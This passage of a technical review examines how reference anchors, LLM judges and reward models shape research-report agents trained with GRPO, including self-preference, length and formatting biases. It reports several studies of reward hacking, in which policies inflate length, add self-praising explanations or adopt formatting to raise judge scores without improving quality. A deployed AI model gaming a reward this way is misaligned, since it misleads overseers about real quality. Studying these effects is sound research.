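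Later experiments strengthened the evidence that models prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries and found that the better a model became at this, the more it preferred them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that judges overrate text they find predictable, whether or not they wrote it. If predictability is the cause, a judge could also favour text from other models in its family, which probably write in a similar way.

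If the judge in RACE prefers Gemini's writing, the extra marks it gives the anchor would hardly affect training, because they would lower the score of every report in a group by a similar amount. The preference matters if the policy can also earn extra marks by writing more like Gemini. It could do so even without an anchor, because the judge would still have the same preference.

Changing the judge may therefore change which style the policy copies. Zhu and colleagues followed the benchmark's recommended setup and used Gemini both to write the anchors and to judge. If a developer instead trained with the GPT-5.5 judge and Gemini anchors used in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, any preference the judge had for its own model family would draw the policy towards GPT's style and away from Gemini's.

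Published RACE scores are consistent with such a preference but don't establish one. Google's agent came first under the Gemini judge, while OpenAI's agent scored almost five points higher than Google's under GPT-5.5. But both companies had changed their models between the two sets of scores, and Google's newer entry ran on a Flash model, from its cheaper line. In the validation by Du and colleagues, any favouritism towards Google's agent was too small to prevent a close match with the human experts' average scores.

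### When overlap with a reference worked

The best evidence against the argument comes from Chang and colleagues, who got good results with BLEU even though it measures only shared wording and so should be easy to exploit. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbot answers. Picking the answer with the higher BLEU score against five model-written references matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time, while picking the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time. For a reward model with 27 billion parameters, the paper gives 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind.

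Agreement with users depended on which model wrote the reference. It was above 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but 69.5% with one from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.78 between this length mismatch and agreement. They suggest that a long reference leaves so many n-grams unmatched that the useful differences get lost.

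They then used BLEU as a GRPO reward, training on 5,000 prompts for which the starting models' answers overlapped least with the references. These prompts came from a larger pool in which people wrote about 45% of the references and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. For comparison, they trained the same models with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and with one pass of supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks, along with two style measures. Markdown is the simple markup that produces headings, lists and bold type.

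| Starting model | Training | Benchmark average | Average tokens | Answers using Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | BLEU | 44.6 | 686 | 71.2% |
| | Reward model | 45.9 | 554 | 90.8% |
| | Supervised | 40.0 | 947 | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BLEU | 33.8 | 922 | 70.9% |
| | Reward model | 36.2 | 701 | 84.9% |
| | Supervised | 32.2 | 1,260 | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BLEU | 32.2 | 578 | 62.1% |
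| | Reward model | 31.6 | 764 | 90.9% |
| | Supervised | 33.2 | 675 | 42.4% |

Before this training, the three models scored 34.3, 30.1 and 29.1. Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three and came close to the results of training with the reward model. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so GRPO alone does not explain the gain. Running supervised fine-tuning for as many steps as GRPO raised its scores to 45.8 and 37.7 on the two Qwen models but lowered its score on Llama to 32.1. BLEU training came close to these scores on the larger Qwen model and Llama, but was almost four points behind on the smaller Qwen model.

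GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers on all four benchmarks, and it might give higher scores to answers written in the style of the ChatGPT references. A human comparison reduces this worry. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-model version in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. These figures include ties, so they support rough equality but not superiority. The annotators were co-authors, although they had not set up the task.

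The other test measured factuality by automatically splitting the larger Qwen model's answers into claims and checking each one against search results. The BLEU-trained version did better than both alternatives on two of the three question sets and matched the reward-model version on the third. The argument from style would not have predicted this result, although the test checks only whether claims have support, so an answer can pass without answering the question.

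Training with a reward model also produced more Markdown than training with BLEU in all three cases. This suggests that imitation alone doesn't explain the style, since a reward based on preferences can encourage formatting more strongly than one based on similarity to a reference. But the table has no Markdown or length figures for the references or the untrained models, so it can't show whether BLEU brought the answers closer to the references in style.

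Training can also spread a habit that the model didn't copy from the references. After BLEU training, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%, although the word appears in fewer than 1% of the references. Qwen models trained with the reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. The Llama models rarely used either opening, and Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified slight tendencies from Qwen's original training. Reports can therefore become more alike during training without becoming more like the anchor. To show copying, an experiment would have to measure both the reports' distance to the anchor and their variety.

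Rewarding overlap may have worked here partly because the Qwen models had so much basic behaviour to learn. They had not gone through instruction training and often failed to do what the prompt asked. When one prompt asked for headlines about bio-energy, the untrained Qwen model produced a programming exercise about fruit. A model like this improves when it learns to match the usual form of an answer.

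### A reward model trained to recognise authorship

Dou and colleagues built a reward model, POLAR, that should be especially likely to teach a policy to copy another model's style. It scores a candidate answer against a reference answer to the same prompt. In its main training stage, it learned to give a higher score when the same model had written both answers. It then learned from 150,000 examples, each with three answers that people had ranked.

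They trained four policies against it on 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference written by a model chosen at random from four strong ones. Average scores over 20 benchmarks rose by about 6 to 9 points, with Llama-3.1-8B going from 47.4 to 56.3. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references barely changed the scores of two policies and raised a third's by only 1.3 points.

Llama improved by 21.4 points on general tasks, but by only 4.6 on maths and 2.3 on knowledge. Several of the general benchmarks use language models as judges, so a more attractive style may account for part of the gain on general tasks. Style can't easily explain the gains in maths. Using four models as reference authors may have prevented the policies from settling on one model's style, but benchmark scores don't show whether it did.

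An example shows how POLAR's reward treats wording and accuracy. The question is how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". A copy of the reference scores 0.7, a correct answer that counts through the letters scores −6.5, and the reference sentence with the wrong number scores −9.5. Changing the style therefore lowers the score by 7.2 points, while getting the number wrong lowers it by 10.2.

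The other example is closer to a research report because it has no single right answer. The prompt asks for a short, witty summary of the novel *Dune*. A copy of the reference scores 0.5, and an original summary that is also accurate and witty scores −6.9. A near-copy with dark wizards in place of the sandworms scores −7.7, so being original lowers the score almost as much as getting the plot wrong. The near-copy still scores higher than an accurate summary that isn't witty, which gets −8.6. These are only two examples, but they fit the distinction between closeness and quality, because they show that POLAR can reward correct answers and still penalise a good answer for differing from the reference.

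### A reference that delayed reward hacking

A relative reward might be harder to exploit, because the policy has to beat a decent answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that they had fine-tuned on preferences between empathetic replies. When WorldPM scored each reply by itself, reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples: the policy raised its score by writing ever longer replies, without the improvement the score was meant to measure. When the reward was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that a reply beat a fixed reference, the hacking began after about 4,000 samples.

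The reference therefore delayed the problem without solving it, and it may not account for the whole delay. Adding it also changed the scale of the reward, from a raw score to a probability, which can't exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues also found that a win-or-lose reward delayed hacking more than a continuous one, which suggests that the scale matters.

Their main training setup is closer to a RACE-style reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references for the empathetic dialogues, and the policy received the empathy reward only when a separate judge preferred its reply. They deliberately chose references of middling quality so that the policy could beat them. With this judge, the reward rose steadily and the length of the replies did not grow out of control. The training curves track reward, length and the randomness of the policy's choices, so they don't show whether the replies began to sound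 like Gemini.

WorldPM had also looked like the better scorer before training. It picked the preferred reply in 98.0% of test cases, compared with 93.3% for the judge that replaced it, though the judge's test was stricter because it had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders. Training then exposed a weakness in WorldPM that the test had not revealed. It could likewise expose weaknesses in RACE that its agreement with experts doesn't reveal.

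### From short answers to research reports

These results carry over to research reports only in part, and length is one reason. Chang and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens during training, while Gemini's research reports averaged about 9,200. If a policy copies a 30-word reference but gets one word in the middle wrong, its BLEU score falls from 1.00 to about 0.91. The same error in a copy of the 2,000-word anchor lowers the score by only about 0.001. Overlap can therefore reward accuracy in short answers, but it gives very little signal about any single fact in a long report.

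A strong model's answer can also be a poor training reference if it is too long, because the length can weaken the whole reward. In a smaller experiment on 1,000 prompts, Claude's references raised the larger Qwen model's benchmark average from 34.3 to 42.4, and o4-mini's raised it to 42.9. Gemini's raised it only to 34.6. They averaged about 670 tokens, while the policy could write only 512. A research agent can write much longer texts, so the exact result may not repeat.

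A closeness reward could also work better for research than it did for these chatbots. When asked about the world's oldest living person, all three trained versions of the larger Qwen model named Kane Tanaka, but each gave a different wrong birth date, which they had no way to check. A policy with a search tool could find the correct date, and if the anchor also had it, a closeness reward would give some credit for the search. But it would give less credit for finding a better source that led to a different conclusion, so it would encourage the policy to reproduce the anchor's findings.

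The starting policy also differs. Models that already follow instructions and write organised reports have less to gain from learning the usual form of an answer. They may have little left to copy except the particular habits of the anchor's author, which have less to do with quality. But if these habits earn few marks, training may do little to reinforce them. The short-answer results can't show which effect would be stronger.

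As of October 2026, no known published experiment trains a policy on closeness to a deep research report and measures both the policy's style and its research quality. The closest is by Chang and colleagues, who measured format and factuality, but their models wrote short answers without searching. The claim that rewarding closeness to a reference report makes research agents copy its style instead of researching better is therefore an inference from how training works and from results on other tasks.

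## How the reference report affects length

Length is an easy place to look for the reference report's influence because it is simple to measure. If a policy's reports grow from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens while it trains against 9,000-token reference reports, this may be because the policy is imitating their length, because the scorer gives longer reports higher scores, or because the questions need more evidence than the policy used to find. These causes should produce different patterns of length during training, but the differences only appear under certain conditions.

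### What each cause predicts

A scorer with a length bias gives longer reports higher marks than shorter ones of equal quality. Training with this scorer should make reports longer until extra text stops raising the marks or the policy reaches its token limit. The reference report's length doesn't affect this bias, so growth shouldn't slow when reports reach that length.

When a reward such as BLEU makes the reference report's length a target, policies end up writing reports of about that length, whether they started with shorter or longer ones.

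If the questions need more evidence, reports should get longer as the number of searches and supported claims rises, mostly on broad questions. A narrow question should still get a short report.

| Situation | Length bias | Anchor as target | Need for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports start shorter than the anchor | Grow past it | Grow to its length | Grow on broad questions |
| Reports start longer than the anchor | Keep growing | Shrink | Grow on broad questions |
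| Developer switches to anchors half as long | No change | End up about half as long | No change |
| Question is narrow | Grow anyway | Follow the anchor | Stay short |

If the judge has a bias toward longer reports, a relative reward doesn't stop reports from growing past the anchor's length. Suppose a RACE judge adds half a mark each time a report doubles in length, and the anchor has 2,000 words and a total of 8. Three reports of the same quality as the anchor, with 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 words, get totals of 8, 8.5 and 9. Their RACE scores are 0.500, 0.515 and 0.529, which GRPO turns into advantages of about −1.24, 0.02 and 1.21, so training most strongly discourages the report that matches the anchor's length.

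A judge might also treat the reference report as a minimum. It could mark down reports that look less complete than the reference but not reward extra text. Short reports would then grow to about the reference's length and stop, while long reports would stay long.

If the policy starts with short reports, they get longer at first under all of these patterns. This is likely with RACE's anchors, because they were written by Google's agent, which produces long reports. Comparing lengths across questions doesn't help much either, since a broad question probably has a long anchor and also needs a long answer. A clean test would be to train twice on the same questions, with long anchors in one run and short anchors of similar quality in the other. None of the training runs described below did this, so they are better evidence about length bias than about the anchor's effect.

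### Length bias in training

The problem appeared before deep research agents, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model scores the answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the rise in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over models trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

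The AlpacaEval benchmark also tended to favor long answers. It uses a language model as a judge to compare a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model of the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input, and used it to estimate how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long. The corrected rankings agreed better with those from Chatbot Arena's users.

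More recent runs give a better idea of what the extra text consists of. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on writing tasks in two ways. In one run, a reward model scored each answer individually. In the other, a second language model compared each answer with another from the same policy, writing out its criteria and a critique before scoring both.

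| Training | Mean length | Mean length of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, one answer at a time | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise comparison | 1,292 | 58 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1,251 | 125 |

Jia and colleagues don't state the unit of length. The explanations, which praise the answer or justify how well it meets the request, account for about 62% of the gap between the two reinforcement learning runs. A research report could grow similarly, for example by adding a passage on how thorough its method was, which would need no new evidence.

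Before training, this reward model looked like the better scorer, as WorldPM had in the empathy experiments. It picked the preferred answer in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs and 62.8% of everyday-writing pairs, compared with 57.5% and 54.8% for the pairwise model. But the policy trained with this reward model scored 2.83 on Jia and colleagues' own writing test, while the policy trained with the pairwise model scored 3.84.

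The two runs also used different training algorithms, so comparing them does not isolate length bias. Some answers in the reward-model run turned into gibberish, which is a more general failure than length bias. The form of the reward may matter too. In the pairwise run, an answer earned 1 for a win and −1 otherwise, so extra text could not raise the reward of an answer that already won.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off, on prompts from Chatbot Arena. They trained each model once with standard GRPO and once with GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), a version of GRPO that slightly reduces the reward for longer answers. Both methods used the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

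| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, standard GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's answers, adding 1,165 tokens. GR3 left the length almost unchanged and scored slightly higher, so the improvement did not require longer answers.

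After standard GRPO, the smaller model's Arena-Hard score was 19.2 points higher, but its AlpacaEval score was 6.2 points lower. The table's AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled but its Arena-Hard scores are not, so part of the apparent gain on Arena-Hard may have been a reward for length. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, which could explain some of the difference.

### How a reference can affect length without setting a target

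The chat runs by Li and colleagues also used a reference response. Write $m(x)$ for the reward model's raw mark for an answer $x$ and $m(a)$ for its mark for the reference. The reward is

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m(x) - m(a))}}$$

An answer that gets the same mark as the reference earns 0.5, and the reward approaches 1 as the answer's mark rises above the reference's. The reference's mark, $m(a)$, can't change the order of answers within a group, just as a fixed anchor total can't in RACE. The growth in length under standard GRPO therefore doesn't look like imitation of the reference. The results also don't show whether answers became longer than the reference, because they give lengths only for the policies' answers.

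The reference can still matter indirectly, through the strength of the length penalty. GR3 replaces the reward $r_i$ of answer $i$ with

$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{r_i}{1 + \alpha\, \ell_i / \bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For chat, Li and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of only 0.00133, so an answer of twice the average length loses about 0.13% of its reward compared with an answer of average length.

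Suppose doubling the length raises an answer's raw mark by one point. If the shorter answer is level with the reference, doubling its length raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, and the penalty of about 0.001 is negligible. If the shorter answer is already seven points ahead, the reward rises only from 0.9991 to 0.9997. This gain is smaller than the penalty of about 0.0013, so the shorter answer scores higher.

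Under these assumptions, the policy first gains by writing more and later by cutting text, once it is well ahead of the reference. Li and colleagues observed this order in training, where length rose and then fell under GR3 but kept growing under standard GRPO. They attribute the pattern to a design that puts improvement before brevity. The formula suggests that the turning point would come earlier with a weaker reference, since the policy would pull ahead of it sooner. Only the reference's score matters here, so a short reference and a long one with the same score would have the same effect.

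Without the penalty, answers would keep getting longer even as the reward flattened. If the only rewards in a group were 0.9991 and 0.9997, GRPO would still normalize them to advantages of about −1 and 1, and would reinforce the longer answer as strongly as if the gap were large.

Multiplying the reward also avoids a problem with subtracting a penalty for each token, which lets a policy raise its reward by writing shorter answers that are no better. Li and colleagues tried subtracting penalties of several strengths, and each one quickly shortened the answers and hurt the task reward. With multiplication, an answer whose reward is zero gains nothing by being short. This makes multiplication safer for research reports, which a policy could otherwise shorten by dropping evidence. But GR3 compares lengths only within a group, so it can't detect when the whole group is longer than the question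 needs.

### Longer answers without an anchor

Outputs can grow longer during training even when the scorer has no length bias, so growth alone doesn't prove that the scorer prefers long answers. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems, with a reward that depended on whether the final answer was correct. On the relatively easy MATH500 problems, standard GRPO lengthened the model's output from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the output shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens and accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. These tokens are mostly reasoning, which a reader of a report wouldn't see.

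The training algorithm is another possible cause. In the version of GRPO that Jia and colleagues describe, the update for each answer is an average over its tokens. If two bad answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 2,000 tokens and the other has 4,000, each token in the longer answer is discouraged half as much, so long bad answers can persist more easily than short ones. Among good answers, the same averaging favours short ones. The net effect depends on which answers in the group are long.

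*O-Researcher* is a useful comparison because it involves full research reports and a RACE-like judge that, as the paper describes it, is given no anchor. The appendix shows a GPT-5 report beside an O-Researcher report on one question, but it includes no judge prompt and doesn't mention an anchor. Average response length still rose steadily during GRPO training, though the paper gives no figures.

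Need for evidence is a plausible explanation, because the reward pays for searching directly. It counts web searches and page visits and uses the smaller of the two numbers, $N$:

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } N < 2 \\ (N-2)/6 & \text{if } 2 \le N \le 8 \\ -1 & \text{if } N > 8 \end{cases}$$

Tool use has a weight of 0.2 and report quality has a weight of 0.6, so raising $N$ from 2 to 8 adds as much reward as moving a third of the way up the quality scale. Searches increased during training and page visits increased more, which gave the policy more to write about.

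The final results only partly fit this explanation. Between supervised fine-tuning and the finished model, supported citations per report rose from 22.6 to 26.0, and citation accuracy rose from 29.1% to 32.0%. The finished model therefore found and used more evidence, but about two thirds of its citations still failed the check. Its RACE score rose by 2.9 points for comprehensiveness and only 0.8 for readability. Better coverage could explain the larger gain in comprehensiveness, but so could a judge that scores longer reports as more comprehensive. Without the report lengths, it is impossible to tell whether the number of supported claims grew as fast as the number of words.

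Taking the anchor out of the reward doesn't remove every model-written example from training either. Before GRPO, O-Researcher trained on more than 3,500 research records and reports produced by other models. Its developers had discarded examples with fewer than ten reasoning steps or fewer than five tool uses, which probably favoured long reports. The policy could have learned its initial report length from these examples, but that doesn't explain why length kept rising during GRPO, when the reward didn't compare reports with them.

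If a RACE-trained policy showed the same steady growth, the growth alone would therefore not be evidence that the anchor caused it. A developer could test the anchor's effect on length by repeating O-Researcher's training with an anchor added to the judge's prompt and the search reward, questions and algorithm kept the same. Any difference in length between the two runs would come from the anchor, and varying the anchor's length would show whether the length of the policy's reports changed with it.

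### Judging reports of equal length

A scorer that relies on length to recognise good research should do badly when the reports are equally long. DeepResearch RewardBench can test this because Liu and colleagues matched report lengths to within 10%. GPT-4.1 chose the better report in 91.87% of the 160 pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, the reward model that Li and colleagues used in their chat runs, did so in 68.12%, compared with 50% for guessing.

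The Skywork model may struggle because it can no longer use length as a clue, or because research reports differ from the text it was trained on. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because it has no comparison set with unmatched lengths. That would take pairs on the same questions in which the better report is sometimes much longer and sometimes much shorter. A scorer with a length bias would do well when the better report was longer and badly when it was shorter.

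GPT-4.1's lead is also less certain because, on sets of three reports, it picked the best one 60.14% of the time, compared with 66.67% for the Skywork model. GPT-4.1 also helped score some of the benchmark's items at an early stage, which could have favoured it.

Many of the correct answers come from RACE, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Matching the lengths should keep most of RACE's length bias out of these answers, but not its biases about layout or tone. A model can therefore agree with the answers partly because it favors the same style. Three annotators with PhD-level training checked the rankings, which gives some protection against this. They initially agreed on only 63% of the rankings, and on about 85% after discussion. Liu and colleagues dropped the cases that remained in dispute.

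One side experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing length bias. They matched the reports' lengths without counting web addresses, which can make up a noticeable part of a report, so the full reports could differ by more than 10%. Removing the addresses hardly changed the accuracy of the language models they tested as judges. These judges apparently don't respond to extra characters alone, although links are easier to ignore than pages of plausible analysis.

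Liu and colleagues also examined 52 wrong judgments by hand. They attributed four to structure or length and 33 to the judge using different criteria from those behind the label. The small share of length errors is weak evidence of how common they are in general, because the matching had removed most of the opportunities for them. Their example for this category seems to have passed the filter by mistake, since one report is 27.0 kilobytes long and the other 6.2. RACE had rated the shorter report higher, but DeepSeek-V3 preferred the longer one. It cited diagrams, code samples, performance figures and clearer headings, so the format may have influenced it as much as the length.

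## Section templates, bullet points and hedging

A report's length, layout and tone can each change without the others, so a developer has to measure them separately to find out which ones a policy has copied from its anchor.

### Counting style features

A policy can copy the order of the anchor's headings, their wording or both. To measure order, a developer can label each heading by its function, such as introduction, causes or outlook, and find the longest series of labels that appears in the same order in both reports. If the series has $L$ labels and the two reports have $m$ and $n$ headings, the overlap is

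$$O = \frac{L}{\max(m, n)}$$

Suppose the anchor has sections for introduction, market overview, causes, challenges, outlook and conclusion, and the new report has introduction, causes, market overview, challenges and conclusion. The longest series of labels that appears in the same order in both reports has four labels, so the overlap is 4/6, or about 0.67. Similarity in wording can be measured separately, for example as the share of the new report's headings that match one of the anchor's after topic words are removed.

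Even reports written independently would share some headings, because the question suggests them. To find the overlap specific to the reference report, a developer should therefore also measure the new report's average overlap with other models' reports on the same question, and subtract that from its overlap with the reference.

The share of a report's words inside lists and tables is more informative than how many there are, since one report may have a single long list and another ten short ones. Bold phrases are easy to count per thousand words. Hedging phrases are best counted per factual claim, so that a report doesn't look more cautious just because it makes more claims.

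Here is an invented finding, first as prose and then as a hedged, bulleted template with the same evidence:

> Office vacancy in the city rose from 12% in 2019 to 19% in 2024, according to the council's property survey. The survey left out buildings under 1,000 square metres, so the rate for all offices could be higher or lower.

> #### Key findings
> - **Vacancy trend:** Office vacancy in the city appears to have risen from 12% in 2019 to 19% in 2024, according to the council's property survey.
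> - **Coverage:** The survey left out buildings under 1,000 square metres.
>
> #### Limitations
> - **Caveat:** The rate for all offices could be higher or lower, and these findings should be interpreted with caution.

| Measure | Prose | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 40 | 57 |
| Headings | 0 | 2 |
| Share of words in lists | 0% | 95% |
| Bold phrases per 1,000 words | 0 | 53 |
| Hedging phrases per claim | 0.5 | 1.5 |

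Both versions contain two factual claims, one about the rise in vacancy and one about the gap in the survey. The prose gives the gap as the reason for the doubt, but the template puts the gap and the doubt in different sections and drops the "so" that connects them. Changing the format can therefore weaken the reasoning even when every fact is kept. This is a problem for experiments meant to vary only the format.

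### Format bias in 2024

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much single formatting features affect the scoring of chat answers. For each feature, each scorer compared 200 answers that contained it with the same answers after it was removed. A scorer that ignores the feature should choose the formatted version about half the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo and four open models, with ties counted as half a win.

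| Scorer | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% |

With 200 pairs, chance can move a result by about 7 points either way, so most of these preferences are not due to chance. ArmoRM rates several qualities separately before combining them. It showed no preference for or against lists but almost always scored text with bold type higher. RACE also judges reports on separate criteria, and ArmoRM's results suggest that this could remove one format bias but leave another.

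Both versions in each bold pair have the same content, because removing bold type doesn't change the words. The list pairs are a less controlled comparison, because removing the markers can turn a list into a string of fragments. Part of the preference for lists may therefore reflect a real loss of clarity in the versions without markers.

People had similar preferences, though usually weaker ones. In a set of Chatbot Arena votes, the answers users preferred were longer and had more bold type and lists than those they rejected. That comparison did not hold content fixed, and better answers may simply have had more formatting.

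Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the bias spreads through training. They removed all answers with lists from a set of preference data, then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

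They then used four reward models to train Llama-3-8B-it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. All four resulting versions of Llama used more bold type and lists than the original. They had deliberately biased three of the reward models, so those runs don't show how strong the effect would be in ordinary training. But formatting also increased with the fourth, whose training data contained no bold type or lists.

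In a further experiment, the effect was stronger when the policy kept generating new answers during training, either in repeated rounds of DPO or with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. GRPO also trains on fresh answers, so it should exploit a format bias at least as effectively as a single round of DPO. Chang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their reward-model runs produced more Markdown than their BLEU runs.

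LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) studied users' votes more closely. Chatbot Arena ranks models by estimating a strength $\beta$ for each one from the votes. The new version added four style features to the estimate:

$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers' values for feature $k$, divided by the sum of those values and rescaled, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on the vote. The estimated effects were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in lists raises it only to 50.8%.

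When the estimate left out length, the effect of lists grew to 0.111. Most of the apparent preference for lists therefore probably came from the extra length of answers that contain them. Style control still changed the rankings, moving GPT-4o-mini down from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th. LMSYS describes the analysis as observational because longer answers may also be better in ways that the features don't capture.

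Presentation can affect ratings more than accuracy does. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Some answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* later found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

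### Newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a small study, found a very strong preference for Markdown in more recent judges. Five models compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so a neutral judge scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Soumik averaged over both orders of the answers, so order can't explain these scores.

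Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest bias, was also RACE's original judge. RACE's criteria might reduce the bias, but a similar approach did not help much in Soumik's tests. When Soumik asked for criterion scores and step-by-step reasoning and showed each pair in both orders, Gemini's bias score barely moved, to 0.74, and Claude's rose to 0.73. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning worked better, lowering Gemini's score to 0.60 and Claude's to 0.49. The comparison with RACE is imperfect because Soumik's judges gave a separate overall verdict, while RACE adds up the marks for each criterion.

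Two human annotators compared 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. With so few judgments, that is consistent with no preference. On the same pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. The gap is large enough to suggest a real bias, but the pairs were synthetic and much simpler than research reports. The paper is also inconsistent about some other results, such as whether two or three of its improvements remain significant after a statistical correction.

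By October 2026, all five of these judges were at least a generation old, and biases can change between generations. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers made an irrelevant change to each prompt and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the original prompt.

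Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older ones. The newer judges also marked answers down for padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. But rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone affected them as much as it had the 2024 judges. These rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and clarity was one of the differences between the better answer and the worse one.

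Lukassen and colleagues did not test Markdown, so it is unclear whether the strong preference that Soumik found has weakened, as position bias did, or persisted, as the effect of tone did. A developer who trains with a 2026 judge would have to repeat the Markdown test on that judge.

Counting changed verdicts can also miss effects that matter in training. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. For four kinds of change, including emotional tone, the median model's probability shifted by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict. The models tended to mark emotional tone down, and rewriting the better answer emotionally cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A developer who used the probability as a reward would therefore tend to penalise the tone, even where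 the verdict stayed the same. GRPO would magnify the shift in any group of reports that otherwise scored about the same.

### How format can enter an anchor-based reward

RACE strips out only the citations, so the judge sees all the headings, bullets and bold type. This formatting affects the reward most directly through the readability dimension. In the charging-station example, readability has a weight of 0.15, so a layout that earns one more point on every readability criterion adds 0.15 to the total.

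A tidy layout could raise the score more if it also makes the research look better. If it adds 0.3 marks to every criterion in all four dimensions, the total rises by 0.3. Removing the readability dimension would not prevent this, because most of the gain comes from the other three.

Scores for the four agents that Du and colleagues evaluated varied less in readability (44.05 to 49.44) than in insight (35.37 to 48.50). The scores can't show how much of the difference in insight came from presentation.

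Reading the two reports side by side might also make the judge prefer the anchor's layout. To isolate this effect, a developer could prepare two versions of the same report, one with the anchor's headings and one with equally clear headings of its own, and have the judge score both with and without the anchor in the prompt. Suppose the version with the anchor's headings scores 0.2 marks higher when the judge can see the anchor and 0.1 higher when it can't. The judge's general taste then accounts for 0.1 of the difference, and the anchor's presence accounts for the other 0.1. Only the part caused by the anchor's presence would disappear if the developer scored reports without an anchor.

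An extracted rubric can turn a heading into a requirement. If the anchor ends with a section on future outlook, the model that writes the rubric might add the item "includes a section on future outlook". In the earlier example rubric, whose weights total 7.6, an essential item like this is worth about 13 percentage points, which a policy could earn with a few general sentences. An item such as "gives a forecast of the vacancy rate and its source" requires some research and doesn't favour a particular heading.

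### Layouts from the prompt or earlier training

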